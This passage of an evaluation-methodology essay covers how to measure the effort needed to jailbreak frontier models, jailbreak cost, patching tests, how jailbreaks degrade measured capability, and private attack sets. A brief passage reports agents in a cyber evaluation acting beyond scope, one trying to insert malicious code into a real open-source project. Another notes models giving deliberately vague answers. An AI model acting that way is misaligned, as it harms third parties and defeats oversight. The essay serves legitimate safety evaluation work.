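Evaluators can compare the effort it takes to break a model across rounds if the attackers in each round are equally skilled and equally well informed. Keeping them equally well informed is hard, because attackers learn from what people publish between rounds. Effort is still worth measuring, since a count of broken systems no longer separates good safeguards from bad ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) states that the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested, in times ranging from ten minutes to more than seven hours.

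### Fixing the attackers

To measure effort, an evaluator fixes the attackers' skill, system access and budget, lets them change their attacks freely, and records how many hours, queries or dollars they use before they find a universal jailbreak. If the developer has patched a jailbreak the attackers know, they lose a few minutes on it and try something else, so one patch can't produce a perfect score as it can on a fixed attack set.

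The time or cost of breaking a model depends heavily on the testers' skill, as FAR.AI found when an expert chose the attacks on Grok 4.5. It also depends on their access. The government testers had an advantage because they could see the scores of Anthropic's classifiers.

Hours worked are a suitable measure for human testers, but they leave out the computing power used in an automated search. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. That total shows the size of the search, but measuring robustness would also require knowing how many jailbreaks the search found and when it found them.

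### Rounds without a jailbreak

Sometimes the attackers run out of budget before they find anything. The evaluator can then calculate a limit on how often their attacks work. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, and the tries are independent, then all $n$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

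Statisticians call this the rule of three. If all 100 attempts fail, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3%. The 0.3% limit for FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks came from the same rule.

The same reasoning works for time if the attackers have a constant chance of success in every hour. A team that searches for 60 hours without finding a jailbreak shows, with 95% confidence, that the average time to a jailbreak is more than 20 hours. It doesn't show that the average is more than 60, because the team may have been unlucky. If a team in the previous round had failed for 30 hours, the bound would have risen from 10 hours to 20 only because the later team searched for longer. A developer could double its bound again by paying for twice as much testing.

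Both assumptions can fail. If 1,000 attacks are rewordings of one idea, they tend to fail together and may count as only a few independent tries. People also learn as they work. A tester may spend five hours working out what a classifier reacts to and succeed in the sixth, so five hours of failure could mean she was close.

### The UK AI Security Institute's times

Testers at the UK AI Security Institute needed about 10 minutes to find a biological misuse jailbreak for one leading model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this a "roughly 40-fold improvement".

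However, the testers used different kinds of attack on the two models. They broke the older model with a publicly known weakness, which worked on 98% of requests. For the newer one, they had to develop a complex new attack, which worked on 89%. The UK AI Security Institute does not report how long a new attack on the older model would have taken. If it would have taken three and a half hours, developing one for the newer model took only about twice as long, and the rest of the fortyfold rise came from blocking the publicly known weakness. Blocking it was still useful, because the Institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack, so many novices would depend on published ones.

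Chance may also have contributed to the ratio. The Institute gives one time for each model, with no range. Suppose that two models are equally hard to break and that a tester has the same chance of success in every minute. One search would still take at least 40 times as long as the other in about 5% of comparisons:

$$\frac{2}{1+40}\approx0.049.$$

Skilled work is probably more regular than this, so luck would be less likely to produce such a large gap. Davies, who presented the same results, called time a "pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones.

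His talk and the Institute's report also compare times across developers, subjects and kinds of access.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Recent models from two developers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, other misuse and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
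| A model with downloadable weights and a well-defended closed model | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The thirtyfold gap between subjects on a single model is almost as large as the gap between the two generations. The Institute explains that developers build some monitoring systems for only one kind of misuse, and that a subject with few harmless uses is easier to block without annoying customers. An evaluator who switched subjects between rounds could therefore create or hide a trend of this size.

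The results from 2026 mainly concern cyberattacks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from verifying the final version. The six-hour figure may therefore apply to weaker safeguards than the ones customers received.

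According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the family that includes Sol, the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some of them within hours. The jailbreaks worked throughout long hacking tasks and did not seem to reduce the model's skill. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the attacks that the Institute reported, but the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. This does not necessarily mean that a jailbreak takes ten times longer to find, because a filter can stop far more ordinary misuse and still have a gap that an expert can find in an afternoon.

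These times are not directly comparable with the 2025 series, because a jailbreak has to survive many more steps in an agent's task than in a single answer. The attackers had also gained the automated method that the AI Security Institute announced in February 2026. Six hours of work with better tools may indicate stronger safeguards than six hours would have a year earlier. Davies said that his team develops more sophisticated attacks each time defenders make progress. A later edition of the Trends Report could compare the rounds on equal terms. The Institute said in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it aimed to publish regular editions, but its list of posts showed no second edition by late October 2026.

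### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI measures effort in money. For its random search, Timm and colleagues divided the amount they spent on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found, which gave about $58 per jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, and an average doesn't show whether the successful attacks are distinct or minor variations on one idea. The team therefore made a second estimate for each model and subject. It imagines an attacker who goes through the attacks in random order, tries each on 8 requests, and drops any that work on fewer than half. He extends the test to 103 requests for the rest, to be reasonably sure that an attack passes the 75% threshold, and stops at the first one that does. His expected cost is

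$$\text{cost}=\text{price per try}\times\text{tries per attack}\times\text{attacks tested}\times\text{redundancy factor}.$$

By this method, a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs between $102 for chemistry and $206 for cyberattacks, and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro costs between $307 and $581. These ranges leave out biology, where the search found no jailbreaks. The dollar figures depend heavily on how sensibly the attacker behaves. For example, skipping the quick check on 8 requests raises the cost of a cyberattack jailbreak for Gemini from $581 to about $6,200. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar figures because it stayed the same under every setting the team tried.

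The redundancy factor depends on how many techniques the successful attacks share. The team first sets aside any technique that appears in every attack. It then measures the overlap between two attacks as the number of techniques they share, divided by the number of different techniques in the pair. If one attack combines techniques A, B and C, and another combines A, B and D, they share two out of four, an overlap of 0.5. For $k$ equally effective jailbreaks with the same overlap $\rho$ between every pair, the factor simplifies to

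$$1+(k-1)\rho.$$

Ten jailbreaks with nothing in common have a factor of 1. If each pair overlaps by half, the factor is 5.5, and the estimated cost is 5.5 times as high.

This correction is debatable as an estimate of an attacker's cost. If 63 of 1,000 attacks work, an attacker choosing at random will need about 16 tries on average to find one that works, however similar the 63 are. The correction makes more sense as a guide to how long the cost will stay low. A developer could block ten variations on one idea with a single patch, but might need ten patches to block ten unrelated jailbreaks.

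Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they used the rule of three to estimate a cost above $14,200 in every subject. Grok 4.5 and Gemini have the same bound for biology. The bound depends on how much the team searched. It also applies only to the average cost, because the rule of three limits the success rate, although the team writes that an attacker would have to spend at least this much. With a success rate of 0.3%, an attacker needs 333 tries on average but has a 26% chance of succeeding within the first 100.

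The estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and Timm and colleagues recommend using the estimates to compare models rather than as real prices. The formula also includes what the developer charges, which can distort comparisons between rounds. If a company halved its prices, its model would become half as expensive to jailbreak with no change in the safeguards. An evaluator can avoid this problem by reporting the number of tries as well as the dollar cost.

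### Attackers learn between rounds

Publishing a new jailbreak method saves time for attackers who read about it, because they no longer have to invent it. But attackers who rely on published methods lose time when the developer has patched them, so the hours alone don't show which effect was larger.

An evaluator can measure how much attackers have learned by having them attack the old model again. In a hypothetical case, a team needs 2 hours to break the old model in round one. In round two, an equally talented team needs 6 hours to break the new model but only 1 hour to break the old one, which the developer has kept unchanged, including all its safeguards.

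| Invented case | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Round one | 2 hours | Not yet released |
| Round two | 1 hour | 6 hours |

Comparing the 2 hours with the 6 suggests that the new model is three times as hard to break. But attackers now work twice as fast on the same system, so the new model is six times as hard to break for attackers with today's knowledge:

$$\frac{6}{2}=\frac{6}{1}\times\frac{1}{2}.$$

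Both ratios are useful. The threefold rise measures the change in the time a current attacker needs, and the sixfold rise measures how much the developer's work has contributed. If the developer had released the new model with the old safeguards, and those safeguards had held up no better than before, the time would have fallen to 1 hour.

The control can also exaggerate the gain. Nobody patches the frozen system, so every jailbreak published since round one still works on it. If one of them breaks it in five minutes and the new system takes six hours, the ratio is 72. Most of that may come from patching that one jailbreak. The Institute's 10-minute result with a public attack has the same problem. An evaluator can run the comparison twice, once with published attacks allowed and once with known jailbreaks banned on both systems. If the ban raises the old system's time to three hours and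 leaves the new system's at six, new attacks take only twice as long to find. The ban can't be perfect, because testers can't forget the ideas behind methods they have read about.

The developer has to do much of the work, because it must keep the old model running with its classifiers, filters and account rules, and let evaluators use it after customers have moved on. Evaluators can struggle to confirm what they are testing even on a current model, as the configuration problem with GPT-5.5 shows. Models with downloadable weights are easier to freeze, but the control would be most informative for the closed systems with the most elaborate safeguards.

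As in any comparison between rounds, the evaluator should match the requests, judge, success threshold and access. She should also assign teams to the two systems at random and exclude people who have attacked the old one before, because they would remember what worked. One team per system is not enough. If times vary as much as they would with a constant hourly chance of success, she would need about three teams on each system to distinguish a sixfold gain from luck, and about 17 to distinguish a twofold one. Few evaluators could spare that many skilled people to attack a system that is no longer in use.

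### Testing with patching included

So far, the developer has stayed passive while the attackers work. In practice, it would notice and patch some jailbreaks, and an attacker with a long project would need new ones. Clymer and colleagues propose a test that includes this process. Their hypothetical developer gives its red team a set of harmful requests and plots the number of requests each member gets fulfilled against the time they spend evading the safeguards. The time to the first jailbreak alone would not distinguish a jailbreak that lasts for months from one that the developer blocks the next day.

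The developer normally patches every 24 hours, but using that schedule in a test would make the safeguards look too weak. A red-teamer who finds a universal jailbreak in the morning could work through the whole set of requests by the evening, before the first patch. Clymer and colleagues assume that a real attacker moves more slowly, because he can use only a few answers a day and spends the rest of his time on other parts of the project. During the test, the developer therefore patches every 24 hours or after a red-teamer has fulfilled $N$ requests, whichever comes first. $N$ is the largest number of answers an attacker could benefit from in a day, which is 3 in their example.

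Suppose the set contains 30 requests, and each new jailbreak takes two hours to find. Without patching, one jailbreak works for the whole set, so a red-teamer needs about two hours of searching. If the developer patches after every three requests and each patch works, the red-teamer needs ten jailbreaks and 20 hours. A real attacker who used three answers a day would take ten days and face the same nine patches.

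Clymer and colleagues then convert these hours into risk by adding them to the time the attacker's project would take anyway. At three requests a day, 30 requests take ten days with an unrestricted model. Twenty hours of searching adds two and a half working days, so the attacker needs 12.5 days to reach the same chance of success that unrestricted access would have given in ten. A tenfold increase in jailbreaking time may therefore deter few people if the project is long.

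The choice of $N$ strongly affects the result. Clymer and colleagues want it to be an upper limit, because if it is too low, the developer patches more often in the test than it would against real attackers. An attacker who expects a patch tomorrow also has good reason to ask all their questions today and save the answers. If they know most of their questions in advance, an $N$ of 3 is far too low. The test also assumes that the developer learns of each jailbreak. In public use, the developer can patch only those that its classifiers detect or that someone reports, so an attacker who avoids both might keep using one jailbreak for weeks.

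When jailbreaks are rare, the test may contain too few of them to show how well patching works. Clymer and colleagues suggest making several edited versions of each jailbreak and giving them to different red-teamers, who then continue separately. This gives more observations of the patching process, although those from the same jailbreak all start from the same idea.

Including patches in the test removes one obstacle to comparing rounds. The developer learns the red team's jailbreaks during the test, and the result measures how quickly attackers can replace them. The attackers must still be comparable across rounds, and some of the proposed rules make that harder. The developer drops contractors who perform much worse than the others, which keeps the test demanding but raises the team's average skill over time, so unchanged safeguards would seem to get weaker. Red-teamers may also use any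 jailbreak they find online, as real attackers would, so their times include the effects of publication unless the evaluator adds a frozen system.

Clymer and colleagues also simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that the developer can't fix. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit, because attackers still need time to complete their projects. The developer allows itself one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access, which is fast enough. That would be too slow for harms that an attacker could cause within a few days of getting the jailbreak.

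## What happens to capability measurements made through a jailbreak?

If an evaluator can reach a model's dangerous capabilities only through a jailbreak, she can no longer measure them once she reports the jailbreak and the developer patches it. In the next round, the model refuses questions it used to answer, so its score falls even if it has become more capable. A reader may mistake the lower score for inability. If she were running an effort-based test instead of a capability test, she would look for another jailbreak and record how long that took.

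A researcher could keep a jailbreak secret to avoid having it patched, but that would leave the weakness open to anyone else who found it. Replacing a patched jailbreak with a new one only partly helps. Jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, some much more than others, so scores obtained with different jailbreaks may not be comparable.

### A rise that looks like a fall

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator has 100 dangerous chemistry questions with known answers. Without safeguards, the old model would get 50 right and the new one 70. In the first round, her jailbreak gets the old model to answer 90 questions without affecting its accuracy, so 45 are right. She reports the jailbreak and the developer patches it. For the new model she needs a more complicated jailbreak, which gets answers to only 60 questions and halves the model's accuracy on them, so 21 are right.

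| Invented case | Old model, round one | New model, round two |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without safeguards | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Answered through the jailbreak | 90 | 60 |
| Correct through the jailbreak | 45 | 21 |
| Correct among those answered | 50% | 35% |

If $c$ is the model's accuracy without safeguards, $a$ is the share of questions it answers, and $t$ is the fraction of its accuracy that the jailbreak destroys, then

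$$\text{measured score}=c\times a\times(1-t).$$

This gives $0.50\times0.90\times1=0.45$ in round one and $0.70\times0.60\times0.50=0.21$ in round two.

The evaluator can find $a$ by counting refusals, but she can't separate $c$ from $t$. A score of 21 out of 60 could come from a model that can answer 35% of the questions correctly and loses none of that ability, or from one that can answer 70% and loses half. Even if she counted all 40 refused questions as correct, the new model would score 61, still below its real 70. She can see directly that capability rose only by testing without safeguards.

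The formula also assumes that the answered questions are typical. Safeguards may let through the more innocent-looking questions, which could be easier or harder than the rest.

### How much accuracy a jailbreak costs

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published jailbreak that had reportedly succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-4, but got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. They suspected that many published success rates had the same problem, so they built a benchmark of 313 forbidden questions, with a judge that follows the graded scoring rule Nguyen and colleagues later used. To test the judge, they had people rate 1,361 responses from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken). On average, keyword matching scored these responses 0.48 higher than people did, and the new judge scored them 0.01 higher.

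Souly and colleagues then tried 37 jailbreaks. Against GPT-4o, only two averaged more than half the maximum score. A low score could mean that the model had refused or that the jailbreak had spoiled its answer, so they ran two experiments in which refusals should not matter. In the first, they applied the jailbreaks to the forbidden questions and gave the resulting prompts to Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its refusal training. In the second, they applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless exam questions and gave those prompts to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to produce worse answers.

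A year later, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss. Experts can struggle to tell whether a weapon design would work, so the team made models refuse harmless maths and biology questions with known answers, and then jailbroke the models. Their "jailbreak tax" is $t$ in the formula above, because it counts only questions that the model answers.

Across eight kinds of attack, the jailbreak tax (the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken) ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Accuracy fell most when a second language model rewrote the question. Retraining the model to answer again reduced its accuracy only slightly, which shows that it still had the knowledge. An attack's success rate did not predict its tax. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two attacks got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26% under the attacks tested.

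Nikolić and colleagues also found that larger models lost about as much as smaller ones. But in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that larger models lost less. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of harmless biology and science questions. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could think for as long as possible.

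The two results may be compatible, because the teams used different attacks. If a rewritten question has lost a necessary detail, no model can recover it. None of Zhu and colleagues' 28 attacks needed a language model to rewrite the question, and 19 of them disguised it in a code. A more capable model can decode more of these. The team read the transcripts and found that Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not.

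Multiple-choice questions also make the loss look smaller. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, Haiku 4.5 fell from 64.6% to 39.1%, losing 39% of its original score. But guessing would get about 25% right, so the model lost 64% of its advantage over guessing.

### The bias can change direction

The results from Zhu and colleagues show that a jailbreak does not lower measured capability by the same amount in every model. If it did, an evaluator could still use one to track progress.

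| Test | Condition | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | No jailbreak | 64.6% | 92.4% | 27.8 points |
| GPQA Diamond | Average of 28 jailbreaks | 39.1% | 87.3% | 48.2 points |
| CloningScenarios | No jailbreak | 57.6% | 97.0% | 39.4 points |
| CloningScenarios | Average of 28 jailbreaks | 39.7% | 73.2% | 33.5 points |

Measuring through jailbreaks would greatly overstate the difference between the two models on GPQA Diamond, because the stronger model handles the jailbreaks' disguises much better. It would understate the difference on CloningScenarios, which covers multi-step laboratory work with DNA, so a single adjustment could not correct both results.

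Patching jailbreaks tends to lower measured capability. Zhu and colleagues note that better safeguards force attackers to use more complex jailbreaks, and they found that the more text a jailbreak adds, the more accuracy the model usually loses (a rank correlation of 0.69). If a patch blocks a short jailbreak and an evaluator replaces it with a long one, the evaluator will probably get worse answers from the same model.

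The strongest attack in the study, the AI Security Institute's automated method from February 2026, was an exception. It got past Anthropic's classifiers in 92 to 100% of attempts on 25 harmful biology requests, and the three protected models lost less than 5% of their accuracy when it was used. Making the attack better at evading the classifiers did not make the answers worse. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on jailbreaks to make a model less capable.

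The loss may be larger when a model works as an agent. In a preliminary test of nine jailbreaks on a multi-step biology task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% of its score on average, with losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%. The same model lost 8 to 15% on the question sets. The automated method did much worse than on the question sets, which the team attributes to not having adapted it to agents. A determined attacker would adapt it, so an evaluator who used the question-answering version on an agent could seriously underestimate the danger.

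All these figures come from one family of models and from harmless questions. Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers, so the averages include many attacks that an outside evaluator couldn't use.

### Testing without the safeguards

The direct remedy is to give evaluators a version of the model that doesn't refuse, with the classifiers switched off. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls the non-refusing version a "helpful-only" model. It includes both this model and the removal of classifiers in the lowest of its three levels of access, because an evaluator only needs to send questions and read answers. Patching a jailbreak does not affect this kind of test, so the evaluator can report every jailbreak she finds and still measure capability in the next round.

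Government institutes already have some of this access. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said developers "frequently provide" CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. It didn't say which developers do this or how many evaluations used such models. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests with some safety filters disabled.

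European rules may extend the practice. Charnock and colleagues read the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as requiring developers to give outside evaluators the model versions with the fewest safety measures as part of monitoring after release. They infer that evaluators should also get these versions before release, but acknowledge that the code is open to interpretation.

Access alone does not guarantee a good measurement. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Evaluators can miss capabilities in that time even if the model refuses nothing. A helpful-only version may also differ from the public one in ways other than refusal, because it was trained differently.

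### Measuring without that access

An evaluator with access only to the public system can estimate how much her jailbreak lowers the model's accuracy by asking it harmless questions with and without the jailbreak. Suppose the new model in the example gets 80% of harmless chemistry questions right normally and 40% through the jailbreak. She would infer that the jailbreak halves the model's accuracy and correct its 35% score on dangerous questions to 70%.

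That is the right answer, but she couldn't be confident in it. With only 60 answers, the 35% has a standard error of about 6 points, and the correction doubles that error. The 95% interval for the new model's accuracy runs from about 46% to 94%, so she couldn't rule out that the new model was no more accurate than the old one, at 50%. She would also have to assume, as Zhu and colleagues do, that the jailbreak damages answers about dangerous chemistry as much as answers about harmless chemistry.

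Using several elicitation methods gives some protection against losing any one of them. Zhu and colleagues combined each jailbreak with ten ways of asking the question, such as having the model reason first or criticise its own answer. No single way was best for more than 20% of the jailbreaks, and relying on one would usually have understated capability by several points. An evaluator can treat the highest score as the best evidence of the model's capability, but she should use the same number of methods in each round, because the highest of ten noisy scores tends to exceed the highest of three.

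She should also record refusals separately from wrong answers. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for using language models to test computer security, did this when it tested models on writing and revising exploits. It recorded 6 refusals in 648 runs, reran those cases, and did not count them as failures of capability. Because models refused in under 1% of runs, it is reasonable to conclude that nearly all the failures came from real attempts.

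Such records catch only explicit refusals, but a model might instead give a deliberately vague answer. When a weaker model answers a flagged request in place of Claude Fable 5, an evaluator who doesn't notice would record the weaker model's mistakes as Fable 5's. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators access to the model's written reasoning, which can help them tell whether it was unwilling or unable to answer.

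### Reporting both results

FAR.AI argues in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should publish test results from before and after they add safeguards. The first result shows how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed, and the second shows how well they work. A company that publishes only the second can make a dangerous model look harmless until someone finds a new jailbreak.

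To illustrate the argument, FAR.AI tested four older models. It estimated each model's chemistry knowledge with harmless questions, then rewrote those questions as realistic requests from someone building a chemical weapon.

| Model | Chemistry questions correct | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
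| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Reporting only knowledge scores or only compliance rates would hide differences between the models. GPT-4o and o1 had similar knowledge scores, but GPT-4o complied far more often. Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as often as o1, which knew much more and would be more dangerous if its safeguards failed. FAR.AI had to use harmless questions to measure knowledge because it had no versions of the models without safeguards, which shows how hard it is for outsiders to measure what a model can do without them.

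When FAR.AI surveyed company reports, OpenAI had published results from both before and after safeguards for o1. Anthropic had published only results from before safeguards for Claude 3 and 3.5, and Google only results from after them for Gemini 1.5. These models are old, so the survey is weak evidence of what companies publish in 2026. CAISI's access shows that government testers can now often obtain results from before safeguards, but the public may still not see them.

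FAR.AI asks companies to say, at a minimum, whether a model exceeds a set threshold for dangerous capability. That would reveal less to potential attackers than a full score, but it would hide most changes between evaluation rounds. A model could improve from just above the threshold to far above it without changing the published result.

### The security objections

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could use a version of the model without safeguards to carry out a cyberattack, and that leaked test results could show attackers how to get around the safeguards. They think developers can manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts, logging their activity and requiring confidentiality agreements. Other industries already use such controls for outside inspections, though developers would need staff to run them.

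These controls mainly guard against untrustworthy people, but models can also cause harm during a test. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cyber evaluation on 28 July 2026. Agents under test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found 19 cases of out-of-scope behaviour. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

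The institute had disabled the filters against cyber misuse, but it had also given the agents access to the open internet. Cutting off that access would remove much of the danger and still let evaluators see what a model can do without its filters, although it would rule out some realistic tasks. The incident is therefore a stronger argument for isolating these tests than for keeping the safeguards on.

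Independent researchers are less likely than government institutes to get this kind of access, so they depend more on jailbreaks. A developer could run the researchers' questions on an unrestricted model and return only the scores, which would keep the dangerous answers on its own servers. But the researchers would have to reveal their questions and trust the developer to run the test properly.

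## How can a set of attacks be kept fit for repeated use?

An attack set stays useful as long as developers can't fit their safeguards to it. To protect it, evaluators can keep the attacks private, replace them regularly, or give developers less detailed results. Keeping attacks private makes the results harder for outsiders to check, and replacing attacks makes new results harder to compare with earlier ones.

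### A private set beside a public one

MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and researchers, divides the prompts in its AILuminate safety benchmark into two sets. Developers can study the public practice set, which has about 12,000 prompts, but not the private official set. If a system does much better on the practice set than on the official one, its developer has probably fitted it to the practice prompts.

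The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark of October 2026 is only partly private. Maple and colleagues took its 264 harmful requests from the practice set but kept secret the attacks that disguise them. These attacks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%, a resilience gap of 7.57 percentage points.

Because the plain requests are public, a developer could train a model to refuse them. If this training cut the baseline to 5% and left the rate for disguised requests at 18.65%, the gap would grow to 13.65 points even though the model had become safer. Readers therefore need both rates as well as the gap. MLCommons plans to take its requests from the official set in later versions.

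| Published | Kept for approved auditors and researchers |
|---|---|
| Each model's overall grade and resilience gap | Each model's results by type of harm or kind of attack |
| Results by type of harm and kind of attack, pooled across models | The specific attacks, the disguised prompts and the code |
| The scoring rules and the judge's error rates | The judge's component models, instructions and thresholds |

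Maple and colleagues treated every release decision as irreversible and considered the worst harm it could realistically cause. A member organisation proposed that MLCommons publish a model's results for sensitive harms only with margins of error, which the benchmark can't yet provide. The samples are small, with 24 requests for each type of harm tested on eight models, so the baseline rate of 1.56% for violent crime represents three unsafe responses out of 192.

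The automated judge adds more uncertainty. On responses labelled by people, it marked 16.4% of the unsafe ones as safe and 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. These rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because a judge with those rates would mark at least 37.9% of responses as unsafe even if all of them were safe, and this one marked only 18.65% as unsafe under attack. The labelled responses were presumably harder to judge, perhaps because fewer of them were plain refusals. Readers therefore can't use the published error rates to correct the scores, and a better judge in the next version could change the scores even if nothing else changed.

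### Harmless requests in the same disguise

Three models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than at baseline, so their resilience gaps were negative. A gap slightly below zero could be due to chance, since each model's baseline comes from only 264 responses. General robustness probably doesn't explain DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gap, because Struppek and colleagues broke the model with an old public jailbreak on every request they tried. It may instead refuse requests that use familiar disguises, or fail to understand them. The benchmark can't show which, because it contains only harmful requests.

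An evaluator can find out by putting harmless questions with known answers into the same disguises. The three models in this invented example get the same score on the harmful requests.

| Invented model | Unsafe answers to disguised harmful requests | Disguised harmless questions: correct | Refused | Confused answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises harmful content | 5% | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Refuses the disguise | 5% | 10% | 85% | 5% |
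| Can't read the disguise | 5% | 10% | 5% | 85% |

A model that refuses questions because they are disguised resists these attacks, but an attacker with an unfamiliar disguise may get through. A model that can't read the disguise may become vulnerable as soon as its developer releases a more capable version. The evaluator should also ask the harmless questions without the disguise, to check that each model knows the answers.

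These controls are especially useful after a patch. If an attack's success rate falls from 50% to 5% and refusals of harmless questions in the same form rise from 5% to 80%, the developer has probably blocked the form of the attack.

Training models to refuse prompts that look like jailbreaks isn't necessarily a bad patch. Maple and colleagues expect developers to train more models this way, and think this may have little effect on ordinary users. That is plausible for encoded text, which few people send for innocent reasons, but less so for role-play, which many people use to write fiction. Role-play and template attacks were also the most effective kind in the benchmark, drawing unsafe responses 35.7% of the time. MLCommons may in future test separately for refusals caused by a prompt's disguise.

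### How scores give away a private set

A private set can lose its value even if the developer never sees the attacks. Suppose a developer adds a role-play filter and resubmits its model, and the attack success rate falls from 50% to 38%. The developer now knows that role-play makes up at least 12% of the set. With enough submissions, it could fit its safeguards to this particular mix of attacks.

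In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an extreme version of this problem in machine-learning competitions. A participant fills in 500 answer sheets at random for a test with 4,000 yes-or-no questions and receives an exact score for each sheet. He keeps the sheets that scored above 50%, about half of them, and combines their answers by majority vote. Each of these sheets matches slightly more than half of the hidden answers, so the combined sheet will score about 58%. On new questions it would score 50%, because the participant has learned nothing about the subject.

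The false gain grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of submissions and $n$ the number of questions, so it grows faster on smaller tests. With 264 questions, the number of requests in the MLCommons benchmark, 200 random answer sheets would be enough to reach a score of about 69%.

In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues produced a similar effect with a common method of building classifiers. They simulated data with random labels, so no classifier could really be more than 50% accurate. An analyst who used the private data to help choose 500 variables would still have measured over 63% accuracy on that data.

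Their remedy is the reusable holdout, which reveals information about the private set only when the public set gives a misleading result. Suppose a developer's system blocks 90% of the public attacks and 88% of the private ones. Because the two figures are close, the evaluator reports only the public one. If the system blocks 70% of the private attacks, she reports roughly 70%, with a little random noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget of such reports. When the budget runs out, she stops answering. She also adds noise to the threshold for "close", because otherwise the developer could learn the private score by repeatedly testing which side of the threshold the gap falls on.

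Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, is simpler. Participants receive a new score only if it beats their previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise, they see the previous best again. Random variations rarely produce a clear improvement, so participants can't collect hundreds of submissions that scored slightly higher by luck. The maximum error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions instead of its square root. In one version, the margin is the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. If a new model changes the outcome of 20 attacks out of 100, the margin is about 4.5 points.

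The Ladder loses little useful information in an ordinary competition. When Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real submissions from Kaggle, a website that hosts such competitions, the rankings hardly changed. It works less well if participants open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An evaluator running a safety test should therefore count all of a developer's teams and model versions together.

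When a new model does worse, the Ladder repeats the old score, which would hide a loss of protection. A safety evaluator should therefore also record the real result and give it to whoever decides whether to release the model. Neither method can protect against new kinds of attack, because both keep the score accurate only for attacks like those in the set.

Researchers disagree about how often repeated scoring causes serious overfitting. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) argues that Kaggle competitions often show it. But Blum and Hardt found little in the competition they studied, and according to *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), a large 2019 study of Kaggle competitions also found little. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) discusses new versions of two heavily reused image tests. Models did worse on the new versions, but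 mainly because the new images were different.

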